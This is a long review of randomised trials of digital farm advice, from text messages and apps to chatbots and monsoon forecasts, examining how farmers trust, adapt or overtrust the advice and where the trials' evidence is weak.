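Information from Reuters Market Light was also harder for farmers to act on. A farmer can buy lime cheaply at a shop after getting a text about it, but a text about prices helps her only if she can take her crop to a better market or use the figure to bargain with a trader. Prices and crop losses also depend on much besides the farmer's own choices, so they are harder to change than what she buys.

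A larger trial in Odisha did find gains in the field. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the state's voice-message service with 13,675 rice farmers, more than ten times as many as in the Gujarat trial. Access to the service improved farmers' knowledge, increased their use of recommended practices and modestly raised yields. The effects were largest in areas with too much or too little rain, according to PxD's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025). If that pattern is general, a trial of the same service in a season of normal weather could easily find little effect.

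### Apps and chatbots

*Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (Mishra, Roopa and Bhatt, 2026) reports much larger effects from a trial in eastern Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. The trial divided 160 villages, with 1,760 households, into four equal groups to compare three ways of delivering an app's advice on soil and water. In the first group, extension agents used the app and passed the advice on to farmers. In the second, farmers used it themselves, and in the third, both did. The fourth group was the control and got nothing. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of farmers who reported digging drainage ditches rose by 40 to 49 percentage points more in the villages where farmers had the app than in the control villages. For crop rotation, the difference was 6 to 9 points.

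An effect of 40 points is about 20 times that of the text messages in East Africa, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Farmers reported their own practices and could guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The paper's abstract contradicts its results by listing drainage ditches among the practices that showed little additional improvement. The researchers asked about 29 practices but present results for only ten. Kassie and colleagues (2024) registered the trial, as *Impact of digital advisory services on behavior change*, with crop yields as a primary outcome, but the paper doesn't report yields. The researchers also planned to use control villages at least 50 km from the others. If they did, something else that happened in one area, such as a drainage scheme, could account for part of the difference.

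Mishra and colleagues conclude that combining the app with an agent works best. Their results support this only weakly, since farmers who used the app alone did about as well as those who had both, and those who had only an agent did worst. Their account of who used the phones may be more useful. Many households had only one smartphone, often used by a schoolchild, and many women could see the advice only if a male relative showed it to them.

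None of these trials tested a chatbot. The main chatbot trials now under way test Farmer.Chat, the Digital Green app mentioned earlier. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes one in Nakuru County, Kenya, with about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages. In 150 villages, researchers help farmers install the app and show them how to ask it questions. In another 150, farmers instead watch a video meant to raise their aspirations. Farmers in a third 150 get both, and the last 150 villages are a control group. The trial runs until March 2027.

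A second trial, in the Oromia region of Ethiopia, covers about 2,600 households in 317 villages and runs until January 2028. Abate and colleagues (2026) registered it as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*. In one group of villages, extension agents learn to use a chatbot. In a second group, they also introduce farmers to it. A third group receives neither intervention.

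Neither trial has reported results. When they do, a finding of no effect may be hard to interpret. The Ethiopian trial can reliably detect only changes in farm revenue of about 21% or more. For fertiliser use, the smallest detectable effect is 0.17 standard deviations. The registration equates this with 3.5 percentage points, but for a practice that 45% of farmers already use, it is about 8.5 percentage points. Text messages in East Africa had an effect of about 2 points. A chatbot may have a larger effect than text messages, but it would have to be much larger for this trial to detect it reliably.

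Earlier tests of Farmer.Chat by the International Food Policy Research Institute suggest that farmers trust advice more when it agrees with their own experience and with advice they have already received, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. This is a sensible check when a farmer has no other, but it makes her more likely to accept a mistake she already believes and to reject a correct answer that is new to her.

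### Why these trials cannot reveal overtrust

Because they are randomised, these trials provide good evidence of whether messages change behaviour. They provide little evidence of whether farmers can tell good advice from bad, because the organisations chose advice they had reason to think was sound. A farmer who followed it counted as a success, whatever her reasons. In the earlier three-village example, the third village would rank highest in a trial that measured adoption, although 30 of its farmers used the wrong dose.

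Advice that is sound for an area may not suit every farmer in it. Fabregas and colleagues examined more than 9,000 soil tests from their study areas. Where the programmes recommended lime, 68% of the tests showed a pH below 5.5, a common threshold for soil too acidic for maize, and 90% showed a pH below 6.0. Using the 5.5 threshold, nearly a third of farmers there may not have needed lime. The researchers counted any of them who bought it as having followed the recommendation.

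These farmers probably lost little, because the programmes recommended amounts too small to damage the soil and the messages raised spending on lime by less than a dollar per farmer. The 5.5 threshold may also be too strict, since lime worked about as well above it as below it on One Acre Fund's test plots. The organisations told farmers to try lime on a small area, test their soil or ask for help before spending much. This caution was responsible, but it means the trials provide little evidence about what farmers do when following wrong advice would cost them a lot.

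To detect overtrust, researchers would need to know which farmers received wrong advice. Individual soil tests cost $15 to $20, so testing every farm in the six experiments would have cost around $2 million. No responsible organisation would agree to send some farmers bad advice on purpose. Researchers can use weather forecasts instead, because even good ones are sometimes wrong.

Chatbots make the gap more serious. An agronomist can approve a ministry's text before it goes to a million farmers, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question, and some answers will be wrong. Both Farmer.Chat trials will measure whether farmers adopt good or improved practices, which may not show whether a farmer followed a wrong answer about a pesticide dose. The researchers could check for this by having agronomists grade a sample of the chatbot's answers and then asking the farmers who received them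 what they did.

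## Trials of tailored advice and how users adapt it

Nearly a third of the farmers urged to buy lime in the East African text messages may not have needed it. An operator can try to avoid this by tailoring the advice to each field. A farmer can also adapt the advice herself, by following only part of it or changing it to fit her soil, savings and available labour. Researchers have tested tailoring by operators in several trials, but they know much less about whether farmers benefit from adapting the advice themselves.

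### The official package in western Kenya

Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended hybrid seed and fertiliser for maize because they had raised yields by 40% to 100% on experimental farms. *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) reports six seasons of trials on ordinary farms in Busia, a poor district in western Kenya. On each farm, field staff measured out three small adjacent plots, assigned the treatments at random and weighed the harvest with the farmer. Some plots got different doses of fertiliser, applied only when the maize was knee high. Others got the ministry's full package of hybrid seed, fertiliser at planting and more fertiliser later.

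| Treatment | Average rise in yield | Average return over the season | Median return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¼ teaspoon of fertiliser per plant hole | 28% | 5% | −28% |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 teaspoon (an official recommendation) | 63% | −11% | −17% |
| The ministry's full package | 91% | −39% | −49% |

The return is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the inputs, as a share of that cost. Yields rose with the dose, but beyond half a teaspoon the cost rose faster than the value of the extra maize. If half a teaspoon per hole costs a farmer 100 shillings, she gets extra maize worth 136. A full teaspoon costs 200 shillings and produces extra maize worth 178, so the additional 100 shillings she spends adds only 42 shillings' worth of maize. The comparison is rough because the doses were not all tested on the same farms in the same seasons.

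Chance could explain the loss on the full teaspoon. It is a much less plausible explanation for the loss on the full package, although that result comes from only 85 observations in the first two seasons. A farmer who followed the ministry's advice would probably have seen her crop improve but still lost money, and she would have noticed the loss only if she kept accounts.

Even half a teaspoon of fertilizer isn't profitable for every farmer. Duflo and colleagues valued maize at its high price just before the next harvest, since most of these families run out and have to buy more then. A farmer who needs cash and sells right after harvest gets less. If her price is about a quarter lower, she roughly breaks even on the same dose in the same soil.

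### Do returns differ from farm to farm?

Duflo and colleagues found little evidence that returns differ predictably between farmers. Location and characteristics such as education and land explained only 8% of the variation in returns, and among the 61 farmers who took part twice, a good return in one trial did not predict a good return in the other. But a return measured on 30 square metres of maize is very noisy, so this test could easily have missed real differences.

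Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, used another method and found large differences in what farmers gain from hybrid seed. She followed maize farmers across Kenya from 1996 to 2004 and used their switching in and out of hybrids to estimate each farmer's return. The average return, before the cost of getting the seed, was 60%. Some farmers would have gained about 150%, while many would have gained nothing or lost. The farmers with the highest returns didn't plant hybrids, apparently because they lived far from anyone who sold seed and fertiliser. A larger group had lower but still high returns and planted hybrids every time. Those who switched back and forth gained almost nothing from hybrids.

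If this is right, many of the farmers who ignored the advice chose sensibly. However, Suri's model assumes that farmers already know what hybrid seed would earn them. That is plausible for a technology they had first tried an average of 19 years earlier, but it would be a poor assumption about advice from a new app.

Farmers also appear to pass up fertiliser that would have been profitable. When Duflo and colleagues offered it at full price with free delivery just after harvest, the share of farmers using it rose by at least a third. The same offer had no effect when they made it later, when farmers needed to apply the fertiliser to their maize. If farmers were refusing only because fertiliser didn't suit their land, the timing shouldn't have mattered. More likely, some of them had money after the harvest and had spent it by the time of the later offer. So a farmer's refusal is fairly weak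 evidence about whether the advice suits her field.

### RiceAdvice

In *RiceAdvice*, the research organisation AfricaRice describes the app it developed under the same name. The farmer answers about 20 questions on her location, water supply, usual yield, available fertilisers and prices. She and an extension worker consider her budget and agree on a target yield, typically one tonne per hectare more than she usually gets. The app then recommends which fertilisers to use, how much and when.

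In *One Size Fits All?*, Arouna, Michler and colleagues (2021) tested the app's fertiliser advice with 700 rice-growing households in 35 villages in Kano, Nigeria. Extension agents gave farmers the government's standard recommendation in 17 villages and the app's in 13. In the other five, farmers got the app's recommendation and free supplies of all the fertiliser it called for. With the advice alone, yields rose by 7% (250 kg per hectare) and profits by 10% (about $120 per hectare). With free fertiliser as well, yields rose by 20% and profits by 23%, even with the fertiliser counted as a cost.

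Farmers who received only the app's advice used about as much fertiliser in total as the control group. According to AfricaRice, they typically raised or lowered their doses as the app recommended, changed the mix of nutrients and applied compound fertiliser earlier. Useful tailored advice should produce this pattern where some farmers use too much fertiliser and others too little.

The 95% interval for the effect of advice alone is wide, from about 10 to 490 kg per hectare, and the results with free fertiliser depend on only five villages. AfricaRice staff also led the evaluation of their own app. AfricaRice estimates that Kano's 124,000 rice farmers would gain $59 million if they all used it. At $120 per hectare and 0.87 hectares per farmer, the gain from advice alone would be about $13 million a season, so the $59 million must include something more, such as gains from free fertiliser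 or from two seasons a year. The gains may not last, since Owusu, Arouna and Narrod (2023), in *Is personalized better*, suggest that farmers would need consistent access to both the app and fertiliser to sustain them.

### Nutrient Expert

Farmers followed the doses from Nutrient Expert, a similar tool for maize, much less closely. In *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* (2021), Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues tested it with 792 households in 99 villages in northern Nigeria. In two-thirds of the villages, extension agents used the tool before planting in 2017 and 2018 to work out a recommendation for each household's main maize plot. In half of those villages, they also told farmers how much maize prices might vary. Farmers in the remaining third heard the standard recommendation of 240 kg of nutrients per hectare.

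At the start, farmers in the group that would get the recommendation alone were using 93 kg per hectare. The tool recommended 242 kg on average, and 95% of them were using less than it advised. Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice*, report what happened after two years:

| Compared with the control group | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and price range |
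| --- | --- | --- |
| Nutrients applied | No significant change | 16 kg per hectare more |
| Farmers using at least three of four recommended methods | 22 percentage points more | 34 percentage points more |
| Maize yield | 8% higher | 18% higher |
| Net revenue | No significant change | 14% higher (about $67 per hectare) |

Even the farmers who also heard about prices applied far less than the recommended dose. An extra 16 kg would bring them to about 130 kg per hectare, a little over half the recommended amount. Oyinbo and colleagues found a larger increase, 26 kg, among farmers who had started below their recommended dose. Among the few who had started at or above it, the effect was smaller and even negative, as expected if farmers were responding to their own recommendations.

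Tailoring the fertiliser dose could not have achieved much here. The tool's average recommendation was almost the same as the standard one, and although its recommendations varied from field to field, nearly every farmer was using far less fertiliser than it recommended.

Farmers were readier to change how they applied the fertiliser they had. The agents recommended combining it with manure, splitting the nitrogen into several applications, applying some at sowing and placing it by the plant instead of scattering it. These methods take work but little cash, and they probably explain why yields rose among farmers who used no more fertiliser than the control group. (That 8% rise is not statistically significant once Maertens and colleagues correct for the number of outcomes they tested.)

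However, the treated farmers all received the same advice on methods, which the control group didn't get. The trial therefore can't show that tailoring raised yields, because the same four tips might have worked as well without a tablet. Adding details about local soil to the East African text messages did not significantly increase purchases of lime, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

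### Where tailored advice changes the dose

Results elsewhere suggest that farmers change their practices more when they can afford the change and believe the advice. Maertens and colleagues report that in a trial in Ethiopia by Ayalew and co-authors, site-specific advice increased fertiliser use by 17% and maize yields by 15%. Oyinbo and colleagues report that in Tanzania, recommendations based on soil tests increased fertiliser use and yields only when farmers also got a subsidy. In India, cards with soil-test results did not change how much fertiliser farmers used, mainly because farmers had little confidence in the cards.

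Farmers can more easily afford to follow advice to use less fertiliser. Maertens and colleagues cite a review of 61 on-farm studies, nearly all from Asia, where farmers often overuse fertiliser. On average, site-specific advice cut fertiliser use by 10% and raised yields by 12%. Oyinbo and colleagues report that rice farmers in Bangladesh who received a simple leaf colour chart and some training used less urea without losing yield. The chart may have an advantage over an app because the farmer compares the colours herself and can see why the advice is to wait.

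Farmers' limited cash may also explain part of the difference between the two Nigerian tools. *RiceAdvice* takes the farmer's budget into account when setting its target, whereas Nutrient Expert recommended that maize farmers more than double their fertiliser. According to *Progress in research on site-specific nutrient management for smallholder farmers*, older site-specific recommendations did not allow for farmers' financial limits either, but still raised yields and profits for the farmers who used them. In *Farmers' preferences for high-input agriculture supported by site-specific extension services*, Nigerian maize farmers choosing between hypothetical packages strongly preferred site-specific to general recommendations, but those most willing to invest were better off and less sensitive to risk. A tool that recommends the most profitable dose for each field without considering how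 much the farmer can afford to lose will mostly suit farmers like them.

### Sensible changes and self-defeating ones

A farmer who stops at half the recommended dose may well be right. In Busia, half a teaspoon of fertiliser was the only clearly profitable treatment. Researchers counting only adoption of the ministry's full package would have classed a farmer who used half a teaspoon with her own seed as a non-adopter, even though she made money and the average adopter lost it. It can also be sensible to try the advice on a small plot, as explained earlier, or to use a cheaper fertiliser with the same nutrients.

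Other changes to the advice also save money or effort but defeat its purpose. A farmer told to plant hybrid maize might buy the seed once and then replant from her own harvest, but Suri notes that replanted hybrid seed yields little more than ordinary maize. In Nepal, rice farmers tend to apply all their urea before planting, and much of the nitrogen is lost when they flood the field. A farmer there could use exactly the recommended amount and still waste a good part of it.

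*Impact of training and digital extension services on agricultural technology adoption* tested whether Nepalese farmers would split their urea into three equal doses, applied at planting and then 21 and 50 days later. About 14% of the sample did so. Training in person raised the share by 6 percentage points, and training with digital reminders raised it by 11. Most farmers still didn't follow the schedule, even though it called for no extra fertiliser. Some may have lacked the labour to return to the field twice, in which case a two-dose schedule might have served them better.

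A researcher who records only whether farmers complied can't tell whether their changes to the advice helped or hurt. A better trial would use adjacent plots, as Duflo and colleagues did. On each farm, one plot would follow the farmer's usual practice, another the advice as given, and a third her own version of the advice. The researchers would subtract the cost of seed, fertiliser and labour from the value of each harvest. If her version earned more than the advice as given, she improved on it. If it earned less than her usual practice, she would have done better to ignore the advice. One farm's results would be too noisy to interpret, so the researchers would have to pool results from farms that made the same change.

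It would also help to know why farmers used less fertiliser than recommended. The free fertiliser in Kano tests this only partly, because a farmer given a free sack may use it whether or not she believes the recommended dose is right. Giving cash to a random half of the farmers would be more informative. If those farmers still used half the recommended dose, lack of money was probably not the reason.

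### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

A chatbot leaves more of this work to users, because it can offer several suggestions at once and they have to decide which to try. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and the control group got a standard business guide.

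On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well did better with it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did worse. The estimated gain was about 20% and the loss about 10% in the first version of the paper, in 2023, and about 15% and 8% in a later revision.

The explanation changed more between versions than the numbers did. The first version suggested that the weaker performers did worse because they asked for help with much harder problems. In the revision, differences in the questions or in the AI's answers no longer seemed to account for the gap, and the researchers attributed it to how owners chose among the suggestions and carried them out. If that is right, a service could give everyone equally good suggestions and still harm the people least able to choose among them. This part of the analysis is exploratory,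 though, and the weaker performers may have had less money to carry out the better suggestions. The revised explanation is worth testing directly, for instance by giving some owners a person to help them choose.

### Kissan-Dost

*Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of a chatbot that takes readings from sensors in the user's own soil and answers over WhatsApp. Five people used it on two plots in Punjab, Pakistan. The pilot was too small to show how well such a service works, but it gives some idea of how people use one. For the first 15 days they had a dashboard of sensor readings, which they mostly ignored. For the next 15 days they had the chatbot instead and used it almost daily. The manager of a sugarcane field postponed irrigation after the chatbot reported that the soil was moist enough.

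On a plot of spinach, sensors measured a soil pH between 4.3 and 4.7, which is very acidic. The chatbot sent repeated warnings and suggested lime or neem oil to raise the pH. A worker there could not afford the treatment but called the advice "solid and correct". The worker had come to trust the chatbot partly because it gave correct local planting times. Those were easy to check, but they are weak evidence that its soil advice was sound.

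The advice was at least partly wrong. Neem oil is a plant-based pesticide and, unlike lime, does not raise the pH of soil. Someone who chose the neem oil because it was easier to get would have followed the advice and left the soil as acidic as before. Ali and colleagues tested the chatbot on 99 invented questions and report that over 90% of its answers were correct, but other AI models graded the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that no agronomist verified them.

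The acidic reading is also suspicious, because soils in Punjab are usually alkaline. If the sensor was faulty, lime would have wasted money and might have harmed the crop. It may therefore have been lucky that the worker could not afford lime, since only a separate soil test could have shown whether the reading was wrong.

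## Experiments with weather forecasts: how farmers respond to accuracy and error

A farmer who hears in May that the monsoon will reach her village in mid-June can't check the forecast before she buys seed. By July she knows whether it was right, and researchers can check it with a rain gauge. Which forecasts turn out wrong is largely a matter of chance, so researchers can compare how farmers behave after right and wrong ones.

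A farmer can check a forecast even if she ignored it, because she sees when the rain comes. If farmers learn slowly about forecasts, they probably learn even more slowly about advice on fertiliser or medicine, which is harder to check.

### Official monsoon forecasts in India

India's weather service has forecast the monsoon every year since 1895. In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) examined whether farmers pay attention to these forecasts where they are worth following. Forecast skill generally means how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline, such as the historical average, but Rosenzweig and Udry measured it as the correlation between the official forecast and actual rainfall from July to September. The forecast had skill in some parts of India and none in others.

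They then used surveys that followed the same farmers from 2005 to 2011 to measure spending on preparing land and planting. Where the forecast had skill, farmers spent two-thirds more when it predicted rainfall half a standard deviation higher, but they did not respond to it where it had no skill. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, found that migration and rural wages also respond to the forecast in areas where it is accurate.

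This looks like appropriate reliance, but it is unclear how farmers could have learned where the forecast works. They get one result a year. If the correlation between the forecast and local rainfall were 0.5, a statistician would need about 29 years of records for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero, and about 85 years if it were 0.3. Pooling results with neighbours would help little, because they all get the same forecast and nearly the same rain.

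Farmers may have learned some of this knowledge from earlier generations, since the forecasts began before anyone now farming was born. People in a village could also share an opinion of the weather service that none of them worked out from its record.

Another possible explanation is that farmers ignore the forecast and rely on their own early signs of a good monsoon, such as winds or spring showers. Where the official forecast is accurate, it will tend to agree with any other accurate sign, so these farmers would appear to follow the forecast exactly where it has skill. Adjusting for differences in local agriculture, as Rosenzweig and Udry do, would not by itself rule this out, but a randomised experiment can.

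### An accurate forecast in Telangana

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment, run in 250 villages in Telangana, India, in 2022. The researchers offered a forecast of the monsoon's arrival to farmers in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon to farmers in 50. The other 100 villages were a control group. About five farmers took part in each village, and over 85% of those offered the forecast accepted it.

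Researchers at an institute in Potsdam, Germany, had produced the forecast about 40 days ahead. They correctly predicted that the rains would start between 11 and 19 June, pause, and then continue from the end of the month.

Before giving anyone the forecast, field staff asked farmers when they expected the monsoon to arrive. Each farmer answered by spreading ten beans over a calendar divided into periods of roughly two weeks. Staff repeated the exercise a few weeks later. By then, the average error was about seven days in the forecast villages and about ten in the control villages, a difference of 26% before rounding.

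The forecast's record would justify a larger shift. Field staff told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the actual date in 37 of the past 50 years, which implies a typical error of about six days. If a farmer's own estimate is typically off by ten days, Bayes' rule gives the forecast a weight of 10² / (10² + 6²), or 74%, so she should move about three-quarters of the way towards it. These farmers moved about a quarter of the way on average.

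Some of the gap may come from farmers who declined the forecast or placed their beans carelessly. Farmers also had good reason for caution, whether or not they knew it, because most of the forecast's 50-year record came from applying a method first described in 2016 to past seasons. Methods often do better on seasons their designers could study than on new ones.

It probably helped that the forecast came through the International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics (ICRISAT), which is based in Telangana and has worked there for over 50 years. Burlig and colleagues chose ICRISAT partly so that farmers would find the forecast credible. No village got the same forecast from an unfamiliar organisation, so the trial can't show how much the source mattered.

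What farmers did with the forecast depended on what they had expected. In this region a late monsoon usually means a worse season, especially for cotton. The same forecast was therefore bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. Burlig and colleagues divided farmers into thirds by their prior beliefs and compared each third with similar farmers in the control group:

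| What the farmer had expected | Land cultivated | Investment in farming | Farm profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early monsoon | 22% less | 0.08 standard deviations lower (not significant) | $401 lower (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Average monsoon | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Late monsoon | 21% more (significant only at the 10% level) | 0.31 standard deviations higher | No significant change |

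The investment measure combines land, cash crops and spending on inputs. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon spent about $440 (31%) more on inputs and were 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop.

The effects on investment roughly cancel out when averaged over all farmers. A trial that measured only whether the forecast made farmers invest more would have found almost no effect, even though many farmers used it. Adoption is a particularly poor measure here because the right response for some farmers was to plant less.

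It is less clear whether the farmers gained. Floods hit the area in July, and only 46% of farmers reported no losses from them. Within this group, farmers who had expected a late monsoon produced 57% more than similar farmers in the control group. Their estimated profit was also about $500 higher, but that difference is not statistically significant, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

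Food consumption per person rose by a statistically significant 7% in the forecast villages (p = 0.04). It is unclear how households paid for the extra food, since farm profits did not rise in any of the three groups and only 14% of households ran a business outside farming. Farmers who planted less may have had more cash left for food, but the increase could also plausibly be due to chance. The evidence that farmers used the forecast is much stronger than the evidence that it made them better off.

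Farmers' stated trust in the forecast rose substantially over the season. On a ten-point scale, it averaged 7.1 among farmers with flood losses and 6.8 among the others. They apparently judged the forecast by when the rain arrived and did not blame it for the harvest. The rice farmer described earlier can't judge her fertiliser advice this way, because the harvest is the only result she sees.

The trial covered one season, in which the forecast was right. Going by its record, the forecast will be off by more than a week in about one year in four. In such a year, farmers who had expected a late monsoon might spend an extra $440 and then have the bad season they had feared. The trial can't show how much they would lose or whether they would trust the next forecast.

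### False alarms and coffee farmers

In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) studied what coffee farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka do after a forecast proves wrong. They studied this first in games and then in a live service run by the Coffee Board of India and PxD, where Surendra and Harigaya work.

In 2023, 1,212 farmers played the games. In one, the farmer helped an imaginary trader choose between two villages in which to sell a product such as hot tea, which sells better in the rain. The forecast might be a 60% chance of rain in one village and 90% in the other. The farmer chose a village and bet one to five points, worth a rupee each, that it would get the weather the trader wanted. The game then drew the weather at exactly the stated odds.

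Most farmers understood the task. After a correct forecast, they chose the better village 87.5% of the time. After a round in which the predicted weather did not arrive, they chose it about 3 percentage points less often and staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less, from an average of 4.2.

In a second game, farmers decided whether to irrigate or spread fertiliser, with a forecast in some rounds and without one in others. The higher the stated chance of rain, the more likely they were to change their decision.

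The live service began in April 2024 and grew to over 27,000 farmers. Every five days, it phoned them with a recorded forecast of the total rain over the next five days. Some farmers also heard the probability of a given amount of rain. A small control group got no forecasts.

Surendra and colleagues counted a false alarm whenever the underlying forecast gave at least a 50% chance of rain and satellite data showed that none fell. Farmers answered 60.6% of calls after a correct forecast, and the rate was 9.2 percentage points lower after a false alarm, a fall of 15%. When the researchers compared each farmer's behaviour with that same farmer's at other times, the fall was 4.5 points, or about 7%. The smaller figure seems more reliable, because it can't result from differences between farmers who got many false alarms and those who got few.

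Farmers also answered somewhat fewer calls after unpredicted rain. When it rained, but less than predicted, the share of calls they answered dropped by only 1 to 3 points.

Missed calls are an imperfect measure of whether farmers act on forecasts. Farmers might miss calls after a false alarm because dry weather keeps them busy in the field, although the researchers adjusted for recent and current rainfall. Farmers who missed a call could also ring the service to hear the latest forecast. A phone survey of about 600 users measured reliance more directly. After a correct forecast, 54% said they had used the service's forecasts for a decision in the past month. The share was 14.5 percentage points lower after a false alarm.

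The fall in answered calls was larger among farmers who had more to lose. It was about 3 points larger for more risk-averse farmers and 5 points larger for those growing arabica, which is more sensitive to weather than robusta. Farmers without working irrigation also reacted slightly more. This fits the action threshold described earlier, since someone who would lose more by following a wrong forecast should demand a more accurate one.

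A later false alarm discouraged farmers less if their first five forecasts had all been correct. It lowered the share of calls they answered by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 12.9 points among farmers whose first five forecasts had included an error.

### Learning or overreaction?

In the games, farmers overreacted when a forecast turned out wrong. The games drew the weather at the stated odds, so a dry day after a forecast of 80% rain was no evidence that the next forecast would be worse. A farmer who understood this should have ignored the dry day. She might have suspected that the draws were unfair, or become more cautious after losing points, but neither was a good reason to choose the worse village.

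In the live service, farmers didn't know how accurate the forecasts were, so some reaction to a miss was reasonable. Before the launch, the service told farmers in one district that its forecasts had correctly predicted rain 92% of the time over six years. The less weight a farmer gave this record, the more one miss should have lowered her estimate of the forecasts' accuracy. If she gave it only as much weight as ten forecasts, her estimate should have fallen from 92% to 84%. Only about a third of the farmers in the games trusted the forecasts they already received, so many probably gave the new service's record little weight.

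Farmers may have been right to give little weight to the forecast's 92% success rate at predicting rain. The region gets three times India's average rainfall, and during the monsoon someone who predicted some rain in every five-day period would usually be correct, so the rate is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds.

Surendra and colleagues model the farmer's trust as a number between 0 and 1. After the t-th forecast, it moves a fraction θ/t of the way towards 1 if the forecast was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. With θ = 0.2, a miss on the first forecast removes 20% of her trust, while a miss on the tenth removes 2%. In this model, early correct forecasts raise her trust well above the level at which she would begin to ignore forecasts, so one later miss makes little difference to what she does.

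This is a reasonable description of learning, and the results on early accuracy fit it. But farmers who heard probabilities reacted at least as strongly to false alarms as farmers who heard only an expected amount of rain. If they had been learning by Bayes' rule, they should have reacted less to a dry week after a forecast of a 60% chance of rain than to one after a forecast that simply predicted rain.

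On balance, farmers seem to have overreacted somewhat, but not enough to harm the service much. Farmers whose first forecast was a false alarm answered only 1 to 2 fewer calls per hundred afterwards. The theory discussed earlier suggests that a service launched in an unlucky year could lose many reasonable users, but these farmers mostly stayed, perhaps because many already received farming advice from the same organisations.

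If farmers overreact because they misunderstand probabilities, explaining probabilities should help. The researchers tested this with extra calls every two weeks to farmers in randomly chosen villages. The calls explained that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten, and that forecasts are sometimes wrong.

Farmers who got these calls reacted slightly less to errors, but they answered about 3% fewer forecast calls overall. The researchers' estimates imply that the explanations would have lowered the answer rate by about 8 percentage points if every forecast had been right and left it about the same if every forecast had been wrong. The explanations would not have noticeably raised the answer rate at any level of forecast error.

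Surendra and colleagues suspect that farmers were tired of being phoned, since they also answered fewer of the ordinary advice calls. Alternatively, repeated warnings about errors may have made farmers more doubtful. In a small survey, those who got the explanations were 8 percentage points less likely to say they trusted the forecasts they used, although their trust in this particular service did not clearly fall.

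### The 2025 text messages

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states, more than a thousand times as many people as the coffee service reached. The forecasts combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and a European model called AIFS, with 125 years of rainfall records.

The season was a demanding test because the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for almost three weeks. A farmer further north who heard about the early start could easily have expected early rain too. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) shows that both models predicted the stall when their forecasts started from conditions on 20 May.

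But one good season is limited evidence of skill. Masiwal and colleagues also tested several weather models on the seasons from 2019 to 2024. In central India, most models predicted the start of the rains about two days more accurately than the historical average when forecasting up to 15 days ahead. At 16 to 30 days, most did about as well as the average or worse, though some kept an advantage for around three weeks. The service's combined forecast may have done better than its parts. Still, the earliest messages, which gave farmers the most time to change their plans, were probably the least reliable.

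The finding that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions comes from a phone survey in only two of the 13 states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025). Farmers mainly reported changing how they prepared land and when they sowed.

A survey like this can show that some farmers received the messages and understood them well enough to connect them with a decision. It can also identify those decisions, which would help in designing the next messages. But the ministry reported no comparison with farmers who got no forecast, so the survey can't show how many recipients would have made the same changes anyway.

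That number could be large, since farmers adjust their plans to the weather every year. In the Telangana trial, 57% of farmers in the control group, who received no forecast, planted a different mix of crops from the year before. The survey in India presumably asked about changes that farmers made because of the messages, but people find it hard to say afterwards why they waited another week to sow. The calls also came from government call centres, and some farmers may have wanted to please the caller. In the East African trials, farmers' answers overstated how many had bought lime.

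The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, whose researchers helped choose the models, published an interview with one farmer, Parasnath Tiwari of Madhya Pradesh. He said the forecast had been accurate, so he trusted it more and would rely on scientists' information in future. By the calculation in the section on theory, one correct result should raise a farmer's confidence that an adviser is good from 50% to only 58%.

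Tiwari had also switched to more lucrative crops, because the message made him confident that the season would be long enough. The messages predicted only when the rains would start. An early start makes a long season more likely, but a farmer can't tell from it when the rain will end or how much will fall. He may have chosen well, but he relied on the forecast for more than it predicted, and a survey that counts changed decisions would still record his switch as a success.

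The ministry could have learned much more at little cost by sending the messages two weeks later to some randomly chosen areas. Surveyors could then have asked farmers in both groups what they had planted and when, without mentioning the forecast.

### Failed forecasts in 2012 and 2026

In June 2012, India's weather service stood by its forecast of a normal monsoon. Laxman Vishwanath Wadale, a farmer in Maharashtra, then spent nearly 25,000 rupees on seed and fertiliser, according to a news report that Rosenzweig and Udry quote. When the report appeared, rainfall across India was 22% below normal. Wadale's fields were parched, and he was furious with the weather office for getting it wrong again.

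His anger is understandable, but it doesn't show that he should stop using the forecast, or that he did. In simulations by Rosenzweig and Udry, farmers who follow a skilful forecast earn more on average, but their profits also vary more because they sometimes invest heavily before a bad season. Even a forecast worth following will therefore leave some farmers feeling cheated, and a farmer with no savings may reasonably decide that she can't afford the risk.

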